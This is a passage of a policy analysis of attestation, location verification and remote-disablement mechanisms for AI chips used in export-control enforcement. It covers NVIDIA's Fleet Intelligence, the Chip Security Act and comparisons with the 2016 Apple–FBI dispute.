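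Some lawmakers and researchers want evidence from the chip itself. Remote attestation lets an outsider confirm what a chip is and what built-in software it runs. Location verification shows roughly where it is. Remote disablement goes much further by letting someone stop the chip from working.

### Remote attestation

Attestation depends on a secret key that the manufacturer builds into each chip and that nobody should be able to read out. The key resembles the iPhone's UID, but the chip uses it to sign messages rather than to encrypt files. The manufacturer issues a certificate for the matching public key, so an outsider can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

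When the chip starts up, it measures each piece of its built-in software, or firmware, before running it. A measurement is a short number calculated from the whole piece, and changing even one character produces a completely different number. The chip stores the measurements where software that runs later cannot alter them.

A distant computer, the verifier, then sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with its measurements and sends back the result. Without a new number each time, an owner could record one good answer, change the firmware and keep replaying the recording. The verifier checks the signature and the random number, and compares the measurements with the values that approved firmware should produce.

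NVIDIA described its own version in a technical post in May 2026. The company creates the list of correct values when it builds each firmware version, and its verification service returns a pass or a fail.

Attestation reverses the roles in Apple's chain of trust, because the device signs and an outsider checks the signature. A chip with altered firmware might still work normally, but it should fail this check.

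A pass shows the verifier that the chip is genuine and runs known firmware. It doesn't show whether the firmware has undiscovered flaws, who is using the chip, what they are computing or where the chip is. But because the key that identifies the chip never changes, anyone who collects the answers can recognise the chip years later, even after it has had several owners.

Chipmakers already sell attestation as a protection for customers. A company that rents a chip in someone else's data centre may not want the operator to see its data. Confidential computing keeps that data encrypted everywhere outside the protected hardware. Before sending any data, the customer requests an attestation that the chip is genuine and the protection is on. Intel offers a service that checks NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips this way, singly or in groups. Export enforcement would use the same mechanism but send the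 result to a regulator, whose interests differ from the customer's.

Attestation could also come to cover more than firmware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that would issue trustworthy reports on how much computing a customer used to train a model, or what data went into it. These reports are meant to keep trade secrets private, but the paper lists several unsolved problems. A government that asks for "attestation" could mean reports like these or only proof of a chip's identity, which is a much smaller request.

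### Location verification

Location verification adds a timing measurement to attestation. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far the chip can be from the landmark, because no signal travels faster than light.

Suppose the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the landmark sent the challenge. The signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum but only about 200,000 in glass fibre. The chip is therefore within about 1,000 km if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 km whatever route it took:

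- 200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,000 km
- 300,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If the landmark is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply is good evidence that the chip is not in China, because even the southern tip of Hainan island is nearly 2,000 km away. The same reply to a landmark in Hanoi would be weak evidence, because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away. The reply would have to arrive in under a millisecond to rule out China.

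Real signals travel more slowly than these calculations allow for. Cables take indirect routes, messages wait in queues, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre estimate even though the chip hasn't moved. An owner can also delay a reply deliberately. A chip that replies late could therefore be near the landmark or far from it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume the worst about such a chip, which would make its owner bear the consequences of a congested network.

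Each reply places the chip within a circle around one server, so using several landmarks narrows the area to where all the circles overlap. Engineers can get a more precise location by learning how long messages usually take in a given region and estimating the distance from that. *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) built and tested a worldwide system that located internet devices to within 100 km over a large fraction of the area. These estimates are more precise than the speed-of-light limit but less secure, because an owner with an unusually fast private line could make a chip seem closer than it is.

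GPS would be far more precise than timing, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, preferred timing for those reasons.

Like attestation, timing depends on the key staying inside the chip. If an owner could copy the key to a second chip, the second could answer from Singapore while the first worked in Shenzhen. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel tried to avoid this problem by recognising each chip from its hardware characteristics. They re-identified chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, though only in small tests.

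The method also has a weakness that better timing cannot fix. Avellar and Grunewald point out that a chip cannot respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert it. The regulator would notice only later, when the chip failed to appear at its destination, and only if someone had a list of where every chip should be.

### How well it would work, and the cost

The most thorough assessment so far is *Tracking AI Chips*, which Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen published in September 2026 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Tracking AI Chips* compares physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and electronic methods of locating a chip, and assesses whether each is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and one electronic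 method, timed replies, met all four criteria.

To compare timing with inspections, the researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Feldgoise told Tavenner that inspections did not find more chips per dollar in any of them. This strongly supports timing over inspections as a routine check, but it does not show that timing would catch most smuggled chips, and Feldgoise called the amount of smuggling it might deter "unknowable". CSET still wanted inspectors to follow up suspicious results, since a missing reply could mean a smuggled chip or a broken cable.

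CSET concluded that location verification could be done at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" and would help by producing leads and making smuggling more expensive. But it also warned that the method has "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which relays another outlet's account of the study, CSET put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is too coarse to tell two neighbouring data centres apart. The method also cannot show who is using a chip, so a Chinese company could rent chips in Malaysia over the internet and they would still pass the location check.

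Avellar and Grunewald are more optimistic and rate the effectiveness of timed replies as "high". They give the same rating to a kind of postal inspection, in which an owner has a day or two to send a randomly chosen chip to an American embassy. CSET rejected postal inspections as not secure enough. The two assessments may differ partly because Avellar and Grunewald count a method as useful if it makes cheating more expensive, even if a determined smuggler could get around it.

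According to the 2024 IAPS proposal, writing the firmware would cost less than $1 million, and running the landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. The second figure assumes 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer. Neither figure includes the inspectors who would follow up leads. Both are still far smaller than the smuggling trade. A *Financial Times* investigation found that smugglers had moved $1 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to China in three months.

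Most of the engineering seems to exist already. Developers have demonstrated a basic version on the H100 using servers rented from Google's cloud. James Petrie, a specialist in AI hardware security, told Transformer that NVIDIA's documents show the necessary key is already inside its chips. Chipmakers would therefore need to write software and run servers, much as Apple would have had to write software for a phone it had already sold.

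The main American proposal to require this is the Chip Security Act, a bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026. It calls for location verification "using techniques that are feasible and appropriate", according to Avellar and Grunewald, so chipmakers would not have to use timed replies. The CSET researchers likewise wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces export controls, to let companies try different methods before it settled on any.

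### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA already runs a system, Fleet Intelligence, that combines attestation with a location estimate. The company introduced it as a tool for keeping data centres healthy, and in November 2026 decided to require it for some foreign customers.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent streams data on the chips' temperature, power use, workload and faults to NVIDIA's cloud service, where the customer can see it on a dashboard. NVIDIA says the agent is read-only, meaning it doesn't change the server's settings. The company has published the agent's source code, which lets customers check what it collects.

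Once a day, or whenever the customer asks, the service also runs an attestation. The agent collects signed measurements from each chip and sends them to NVIDIA's verifier, and the result appears on the dashboard. Attestation works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, though the service also monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100. NVIDIA chose this limit for the product, since Intel's service can already attest an H100. For Hopper chips, a regulator reading a Fleet Intelligence report would have weaker proof of which chip sent the data.

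According to PC Guide, which cites Reuters, NVIDIA estimates a chip's location by timing the communication between the chip and NVIDIA's servers. The estimate is about as accurate as guessing a computer's location from its internet address. That would usually identify the right country, though it may be unreliable near a border.

The customer can put the results into a report and show it to BIS in an audit. NVIDIA said in November that Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips, but these are chips whose owners have installed the agent, and smugglers have good reason not to install it. The tool is therefore better at helping an honest company show that it has complied than at finding a stolen chip. Making it compulsory helps, because a customer who must report on 1,000 chips and can account for only 800 has to explain the missing 200.

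NVIDIA sells the chips, times the replies and decides whether the firmware passes. The CSET researchers advised against this sort of arrangement. They wanted a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, because a chipmaker that loses sales when it reports a customer has a conflict of interest.

### Remote disablement

There are two ways to stop a chip remotely. The simpler one is a direct command, which someone with the right key signs and the chip verifies before stopping. A smuggler can block the command by keeping the chip off the internet.

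The alternative is a chip that works only while it holds a valid licence, which its owner must keep renewing. Cutting the connection doesn't help the smuggler, because the chip stops when its licence expires. The drawback is that honest customers also depend on the licence issuer. If it had a long outage or went out of business, their chips would stop too.

O'Gara and colleagues describe how such a scheme could work, drawing on earlier designs by Gabriel Kulp, James Petrie and others. The issuer writes and signs a licence that allows a certain amount of computing, and the chip checks the signature against a public key in memory that nobody can change. The licence can name a single chip, which stops the owner from using the licence on others. It can also carry a unique number so that the chip can refuse to accept it twice.

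A meter inside the chip measures how much the owner uses it. The meter could count time, electricity or data moved in and out of memory, but Petrie prefers clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. They are fairly hard to falsify and give a good indication of how much computing the chip has done. A chip running at 2 billion cycles a second would use about 5 quadrillion in 30 days, so a licence for that number would last about a month if the chip ran constantly and two months if it were idle half the time.

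The designers call this offline licensing because the chip does not need to be connected to the internet. An operator could fetch the licence on another computer and load it by hand. This matters for data centres kept offline for security, where location verification by timed replies cannot work.

When the licence runs out, the chip could stop completely, slow down, or lose only some of its abilities. A related idea is to limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of linked chips, so this limit could prevent a big training run while still allowing smaller jobs.

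With a one-month licence, a smuggler could use a stolen chip for a month, but an honest owner would also have up to a month to fix a failed renewal. A one-day licence would make theft nearly pointless, but if a renewal failed over a long weekend, an honest owner's chips could stop working until the licensing office reopened.

Licensing has commercial precedents. Many personal computers use Secure Boot, which resembles Apple's chain of trust. Intel On Demand requires customers to buy a licence to unlock some functions of Intel's processors. Neither had to withstand a government that wanted to keep using the hardware. O'Gara and colleagues describe research on licences for AI chips as "nascent".

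One practical problem is that if a chipmaker added a licence check in a firmware update, the owner might reinstall the older version that lacked it. The H100 appears to have some protection against this, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) judges it probably too weak, so a secure scheme might have to wait for new chips.

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. It would put a secure processor alongside the AI chip, protect both against tampering, and have the processor enforce rules about what the chip may do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a FlexHEG could easily check the chip's location too, but a strong one would make such checks unnecessary because outsiders could enforce the rules wherever the chip was. Such controls might also help chipmakers. O'Gara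 and colleagues argue that a government confident in them could allow sales to more countries, though they admit that the confidence might need to be "extremely high".

Governments have shown more interest in locating chips than in disabling them, but the two are easy to combine. The issuer of a chip's licence could refuse to renew it unless the chip had passed a recent location check. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper licence.

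The Chip Security Act says it may not be read as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page in favour of the bill, quotes this passage and says the bill "explicitly forbids" such mechanisms. That overstates the passage, which stops officials from using the Act to demand a kill switch but doesn't stop a chipmaker from adding one or Congress from requiring one later.

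### Comparison with the 2016 order

The table compares each feature with the software that Magistrate Judge Pym ordered Apple to write.

| | The 2016 order | Remote attestation | Location verification | Remote disablement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an outsider read user data? | Yes, the files on the phone | No, only the chip's identity and firmware | No, only its approximate location, though Fleet Intelligence also collects usage figures | No, but an outsider can stop the user's work |
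| One-off or standing? | One-off, though Apple could have reused the software | Standing | Standing | Standing |
| Does the owner know and consent? | Yes, the county agreed to the search | Usually, and customers often ask for it | The owner knows, but may have to agree in order to buy | The owner may accept the feature, but would rarely agree to its use |
| Who holds the keys? | Apple | Each chip holds its own, and the chipmaker vouches for it | The same, and the landmarks' operator controls the results | The licence issuer, or whoever can sign the stop command |
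| One device or all? | One phone | Every chip with the feature | Every chip the rule covers | Every chip with the feature, though a licence or command can name just one |

All three features seem to threaten user privacy much less than the FBI's request did. Apple's customers worried about strangers reading their messages and photos, and neither a firmware measurement nor a reply time contains such personal data. The usage figures in Fleet Intelligence are more sensitive, because a competitor could use months of power and workload data to work out when a company was training a large model. Disablement reads no data but could do a data centre more damage than a leak would, so privacy is a poor measure of how much power a feature gives an outsider.

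Unlike the task the court ordered Apple to do in 2016, location verification has no comparable end point, because a chip that was in Singapore on Monday could be on a ship by Friday. The checks are useful only if they continue for as long as the chip is worth smuggling.

Consent also works differently with AI chips. In 2016 the phone's owner was on the government's side, but the owner of AI chips is often the party the government suspects. NVIDIA first described its monitoring software as opt-in and installed by the customer, which counts as consent if customers can decline and still buy the chips. Once the software becomes a condition of sale, customers still know about it but have much less choice. Even then, an operator can switch off the software and face the consequences, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops working if its owner rejects the licence.

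The keys differ most in what they let their holder do. A chip's attestation key can sign only statements from that chip, so someone who extracted it could impersonate one chip. The holder of a disablement key could send commands that every chip would obey, which makes that key much more like Apple's signing key. NVIDIA says that its chips have no kill switch, but it signs their firmware, so it could in principle write an update that stopped them working. A data centre operator would ordinarily have to install such an update, unlike the software in the 2016 order, which the FBI wanted to load onto a locked phone. A built-in disablement feature would remove the need for the operator to install anything.

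## What chipmakers have said and done

As of early December 2026, no American law required chipmakers to support attestation, location checks or remote disablement, though the Chip Security Act could soon require location checks. Companies had been arguing about the bill for eighteen months. In that time, NVIDIA went from warning publicly and broadly about remote controls to requiring some customers to run a tool that reports where their chips are.

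### What the bill requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the House on 15 May 2025 with three other Republicans and four Democrats. Tom Cotton, also a Republican, sponsors the Senate version. The original House text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on export-controlled AI chips before they went abroad. Companies with an export licence would also have had to report credible information that a chip was in an unauthorised place, was with an unauthorised user, or had been tampered with.

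The department only had to study more intrusive features. It had a year to examine ways of checking what a chip was computing and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, which could include a kill switch. But if the Commerce Secretary judged a feature appropriate, the secretary would have had to require it within two years, without another vote in Congress.

Later drafts gave officials more choice. A July 2025 redraft filed with the U.S. House of Representatives counted on-site audits as a "chip security mechanism". The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us (*Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares this revision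 with the original.

| | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement due | 180 days after the bill becomes law | One year after, following a study due at 210 days |
| What must protect an exported chip | Location verification | Site audits, a trusted company's statements, timed replies, or another method officials accept |
| Checking what a chip computes, or changing how a smuggled chip works | Officials must study both | Neither is on the list for study |
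| Extra features later | Officials must require any they find appropriate | Officials may require them |
| Kill switches and geofencing | No mention | The bill does not direct officials to require them |
| New hardware for location checks | No mention | The bill does not direct officials to require it |
| Waiver | None | Possible on narrow grounds |

The June version also covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. The original would have covered some high-end consumer graphics cards, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* pointed out.

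The second row matters most. Under the bill's June text, the Commerce Department could accept regular audits instead of location verification, or a statement from a trusted American company that it can account for all its chips. (The bill calls these statements "attestations", but they are made by people and are unrelated to the signed report a chip produces.) The department could also set different rules for different regions and companies. The bill's supporters still tend to describe it as a location-tracking law, and Senator Cotton's office wrote in a March 2026 letter that it "would require location verification".

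*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, makes a good objection to the audits. The bill calls them "periodic", which allows a smuggler to learn the date and move things around beforehand. The dummy servers in the alleged Super Micro scheme suggest how a smuggler might deceive the auditors. Rehman also quotes the committee's March wording, which required verification "to the maximum extent practicable". By June the requirement applied only as far as it was consistent with the department's own recommendations to Congress.

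Rehman also complains that the deadlines are too long. If the June text became law at the end of 2026, the first rule would be due at the end of 2027. The department would have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger features and could then take two more years to require them, so chips might not need those features until the end of 2030. CSET's researchers, who wanted a period of experimentation first, would probably see some of this delay as an advantage.

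The clause on kill switches offers chipmakers less reassurance than it seems to, because another clause leaves the secretary's other powers under export-control law unchanged.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, correctly argues that a location check gathers far less than chipmakers already collect about their customers' power use and temperatures. But its claim that the bill "does not permit government surveillance" is too strong, because both versions let the department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user. Under the June text, officials could demand the information from anyone who had designed, sold, shipped or guarded the chip. A register of who has every advanced American chip abroad would reveal a great deal, even though one ping from a chip reveals very little, and foreign governments might well call it surveillance.

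Running all this would cost the government very little. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would create enough extra work for ten people at the department, costing $12 million through 2031. Ten people could not visit many data centres, especially as they would also have to write the rules, process licence applications and look for unlicensed exporters. This is an argument for the automated checks that the bill no longer requires.

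### The defence bill

Huizenga had already tried to attach the Chip Security Act to a defence bill in August 2025, when he drafted the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), but the measure did not become law that year. Legislators often attach other measures to the annual defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

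The second attempt has gone much further. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the bill. One was the Chip Security Act. Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the three bills needed, and says House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. On 7 December, Scott backed chip-tracking technology in a television interview and said the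 three bills could accompany the next legislation Congress passed, according to EconoTimes' *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China* (2026).

House Republicans then published the defence bill. RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, described its limits on chip sales in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026). Under the bill, shipments of certain chips to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume shipped to customers for use in the United States, and the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran. The report does not mention chip tracking, so it does not show whether the Chip Security Act survived the final drafting. The leaders' agreement makes that likely, but the defence bill had not yet become law on 9 December.

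### NVIDIA's case against kill switches

NVIDIA published its main statement on remote controls in August 2025. The week before, Chinese regulators had summoned its executives to ask about possible tracking features in one of its chips, and the White House had just confirmed that it was considering chip tracking. The company therefore had to reassure Chinese buyers that no such controls existed and persuade American officials not to demand any.

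NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* begins by listing machines that depend on the company's processors, including MRI scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars. It then states that NVIDIA's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Outsiders cannot easily check whether the chips have them, because only NVIDIA can see everything that goes into its chips and firmware. The statement gives several arguments, of uneven quality, for why the chips should not have them.

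NVIDIA argued that a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would destroy trust in American technology. It favoured layers of protection so that no single weakness could shut a system down, and a kill switch would be such a weakness. This is its best argument, though NVIDIA's own firmware signing key already gives its holder some of the power that a kill switch would.

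NVIDIA's legal and historical arguments are poor. According to the company, "established law" requires companies to fix vulnerabilities and not to create them, but its post cites no statute, and one US statute, CALEA, requires telephone carriers to build in wiretap access. NVIDIA also claimed that until recently everyone accepted this policy. Its examples were Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws that governments and companies worked together to fix. But a few lines later it mentioned a counterexample, the Clipper chip, which the US government promoted. NVIDIA said that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the software, but Matt Blaze's best-known finding was a way for users to shut the government out.

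NVIDIA also responded to the argument that chips could have remote controls because owners can already locate or erase a lost phone remotely. The company replied that "optional software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors". It likened a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for a customer's parking brake.

NVIDIA draws the right distinction. A remote wipe can destroy everything on a phone, so it is at least as drastic as switching off a chip, but it protects the owner because the owner gives the command. If San Bernardino County's management app had been on Farook's phone, nobody would have called it a backdoor. However, a control that a smuggler could decline to install would be useless against smuggling. NVIDIA's distinction explains why customers accept phone-finding features, but it doesn't show that a government should never want a control that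 the user cannot refuse.

The words "optional" and "software" also allow for many kinds of features. NVIDIA said it supported transparent software for diagnostics, monitoring and updates, provided that the customer knew and consented. In its post, NVIDIA opposed controls that are secret or that disable chips remotely, but it took no position on location verification and so did not reject tracking. The bill in Congress at the time required location verification, but only a study of anything resembling a kill switch. Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, did want to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, so NVIDIA was opposing something a legislator wanted.

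NVIDIA did not mention Apple or the San Bernardino case in its post, even in the passage about phones, but its arguments overlap heavily with Apple's. Both companies said that a way in would attract attackers and that customers would stop trusting them. The main difference is that Apple talked mostly about strangers reading private data, while NVIDIA talked mostly about strangers stopping machines.

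### The argument over feasibility

While NVIDIA argued from principle, the industry's trade groups focused on whether tracking would work. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), TechNet and other groups asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the bill's "burdensome" requirements, according to Transformer. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

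Meanwhile, NVIDIA had been building location verification software. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had privately demonstrated the software, which could indicate which country a chip was in. It would be an optional update for customers. The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, which NVIDIA announced in December 2025.

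Three months later, the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which NVIDIA belongs, was still calling the technology untested. Its *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". John Neuffer, its president, warned that rushing complex and costly features into law could undermine trust in American chips. The objection was stronger against the original bill, which offered no alternative to location verification, than against the version the committee approved later that month.

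Foster then gave an account that undercut the SIA. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) summarises his November interview with *MIT Technology Review*, in which he said that NVIDIA's representatives had never put anything in writing but had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". NVIDIA did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm this.

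Foster is recalling private conversations from memory and is a cosponsor of the bill, but his account is credible. He has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood an engineer. By November, NVIDIA had been offering a location-estimating tool for almost a year. CSET researchers had also concluded that location verification was feasible.

The two sides may have had different ideas of what counts as feasible. NVIDIA's engineers could easily have been confident that they could write the software, as Foster reported, without believing that it would work in every data centre or defeat a determined smuggler. CSET's warning about "significant shortcomings" gives the SIA some support on whether the software would work in practice. But the SIA's statement did not distinguish between whether the mechanism could be built and how well it would work. It would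 be misleading for the SIA to tell Congress that a mechanism may be infeasible if the SIA's largest member can build it and doubts only how well it will stop cheating.

Apple was more candid about feasibility. It admitted in February 2016 that it could write the software the FBI wanted, and then had to argue that it shouldn't. Companies that say they can't build something have a weaker position over time, because their argument fails once somebody produces a working version.

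### Other companies

The chip industry and its customers do not all agree on mandatory location tracking. NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reports that six companies wrote to congressional leaders in June 2026 in favour of the bill. They expected better checks to bring "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" and new markets. Their reasoning is plausible if officials now refuse sales because they can't tell where the chips will end up. Even under the June text, though, the Commerce Department would only report any recommendations for loosening export controls in exchange for safer chips.

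NVIDIA's American rivals, AMD and Intel, also belong to the SIA, but a trade association's statement is weak evidence of what each member thinks. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, reported in September that AMD had joined NVIDIA in lobbying the White House to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill. Mills singles out the AI Overwatch Act. A company can oppose a ban on sales to China without objecting to location checks on chips it sells to Malaysia, so we can infer little from this lobbying about AMD's view of tracking. Intel's record is mixed, since it backed Apple in 2016 and now sells a service that attests NVIDIA's chips.

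### The November requirement and the Senate hearing

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are outside the United States. It would also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery, apply the government's new rules on remote access to chips worldwide, and hire a chief compliance officer. The company said it supported a law to give those rules a stronger legal basis. It was vaguer about smuggling, saying it looked forward to "working with Congress and the Administration".

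The requirement is consistent with NVIDIA's earlier statements about kill switches, because Fleet Intelligence cannot stop a chip. It fits less well with the company's defence of phone-finding features, which depended on their being optional. NVIDIA apparently chose neoclouds because they rent chips to many outside users and sometimes operate in the countries that smugglers use. The announcement does not cover other foreign buyers, such as universities, manufacturers and ordinary resellers, so smugglers have an obvious way to avoid the requirement.

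The timing suggests that political pressure strongly influenced the decision. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, faced House investigators the next day and the Senate Banking Committee two days after that. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, he told Scott that he believed smugglers were getting computers with NVIDIA's chips into China. Huang said the company had developed Fleet Intelligence to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In August 2025 NVIDIA had praised monitoring software as a service to customers, but Huang was now presenting it to senators as a means of enforcement.

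Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of misleading the public by saying there was no evidence of chips going to China. He denied lying and said he believed Megaspeed had not diverted any. Senator Mike Rounds asked why NVIDIA had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Huang said inspectors visiting the customer's data centres had the impression that "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes".

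That answer supports the case for attestation, which would have given NVIDIA a list of the chips that failed to respond instead of a suspicion about some boxes.

In his opening statement, Scott complained about smuggling, middlemen in other countries, and Chinese developers who use chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). He asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", but he did not call for a way to switch chips off. Location checks would help against the smugglers and middlemen but not against remote use.

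### Export licences as leverage

NVIDIA's opposition differs from Apple's refusal because Apple was contesting a court order, and nobody has ordered NVIDIA to put a tracking feature or a kill switch in its chips. NVIDIA and its trade association have lobbied against a proposed rule, which is routine for companies, and NVIDIA has built much of what the rule would require.

The government also has a power over chipmakers that it lacked over Apple in 2016. The FBI could not stop Apple from selling iPhones, so it needed a court order to compel Apple's help. NVIDIA needs a licence to export controlled advanced chips, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, can refuse to grant one.

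The Congressional Budget Office estimated what the bill would cost business. Federal law requires the office to identify "mandates", the duties a bill would impose on companies. It decided that requiring companies to fit security mechanisms to get or keep an export licence was not a mandate. Exporters already need the licence and have no presumption that they will receive it, so the government would be adding a condition to a permission it could already withhold. The only mandate the office found was a duty to hand over information when asked, which would apply to companies that don't need a licence. It expected this duty to cost less than $214 million a year, the threshold for a significant burden.

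The office was applying an accounting rule, not deciding what the Constitution allows. Still, its reasoning shows why Apple's best legal argument is of little use to chipmakers. Apple argued that no statute let the government force it to work. A chipmaker that dislikes a licence condition can give up the sale, so the government isn't forcing it to work. Giving up the sale may be ruinous, but the condition is still easier to defend in court than an order to work.

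BIS's leverage also does not depend on the Chip Security Act. Officials who can refuse a licence can usually make tracking a condition of granting it, so the Act would mainly require them to do what they can already choose to do. Apple was free of the order once the government dropped its case in 2016, but chip exporters would still have to ask BIS for licences if the industry defeated this bill.

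The June text does not apply to chips in the United States, so NVIDIA could sell untracked chips there. Its licence condition would apply when a company exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country, so it would not cover chips already abroad as long as their owners keep them where they are.

Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that in the new year he would introduce a stricter bill requiring licences to operate advanced chips. If the bill resembles the plan he described in 2025, the government would keep its leverage after a chip was delivered.

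## Commercial reasons for refusing

In 2016 the government accused Apple of refusing to help the FBI in order to protect its business and brand. As evidence, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted Apple's website, which said, "Unlike our competitors, Apple cannot bypass your passcode". In its Q&A for customers, Apple replied, "Absolutely not. Nothing could be further from the truth", and said it was protecting the people who rely on iPhones.

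Apple's denial is too strong. A company that tells customers its phones are harder to open than its competitors' is using security to sell phones. Protecting customers is also a good way of keeping them, so Apple didn't have to choose between the two motives. But the government's account is too simple as well. The *New York Times* reported that Apple had asked the FBI to file its application under seal, which a company looking for publicity would hardly do. (Apple may also have wanted to avoid a public fight over a terrorist's phone.)

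The Justice Department told Judge Pym that marketing concerns were "not legally cognizable", meaning that a court could not take them into account. Accusing Apple of acting on such concerns therefore did little for the department's legal case. The Los Angeles Times (2016) described the filing as "aimed at public opinion as much as the judge".

Apple's argument could be sound even if the company gained commercially by refusing. The danger of the software the FBI requested depended on how Apple signs code and how well it guards its signing key, not on what Apple stood to earn.

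A company's profit motive matters when outsiders have to take its word for something. Apple's admission that it could write the software the FBI wanted, and its modest estimate of the work, which prosecutors quoted, are easy to believe because they hurt Apple's case. Its engineer's claim that someone could adapt the software to another phone in "only minutes" deserves more caution, since it helped Apple and no outsider could test it. Susan Landau's warnings about routine unlocking carry more weight here because she was not selling phones.

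NVIDIA's claims also need to be weighed against its commercial interests. Its customers want to hear that its chips have no kill switches, and only NVIDIA can fully check that claim. Its engineers' reported remark that they could of course build chip tracking is more believable because it undercut the industry's lobbying. The government also had its own interests in 2016, and at least one FBI manager was sorry to see the case against Apple end.

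### What the business argument assumes

Neither company has set out the commercial case for refusing in full, and Apple could hardly have done so after denying that it had one. The case needs four premises:

1. Buyers value a product that its maker cannot open or stop.
2. They would notice if the maker gained that ability.
3. They could buy something else.
4. The profit on the lost sales would exceed the cost of refusing.

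A company that refuses pays lawyers' fees and angers politicians. If it loses in court and still won't comply, it also faces penalties for contempt. A chipmaker could lose export licences.

### Evidence from Apple and the cloud companies

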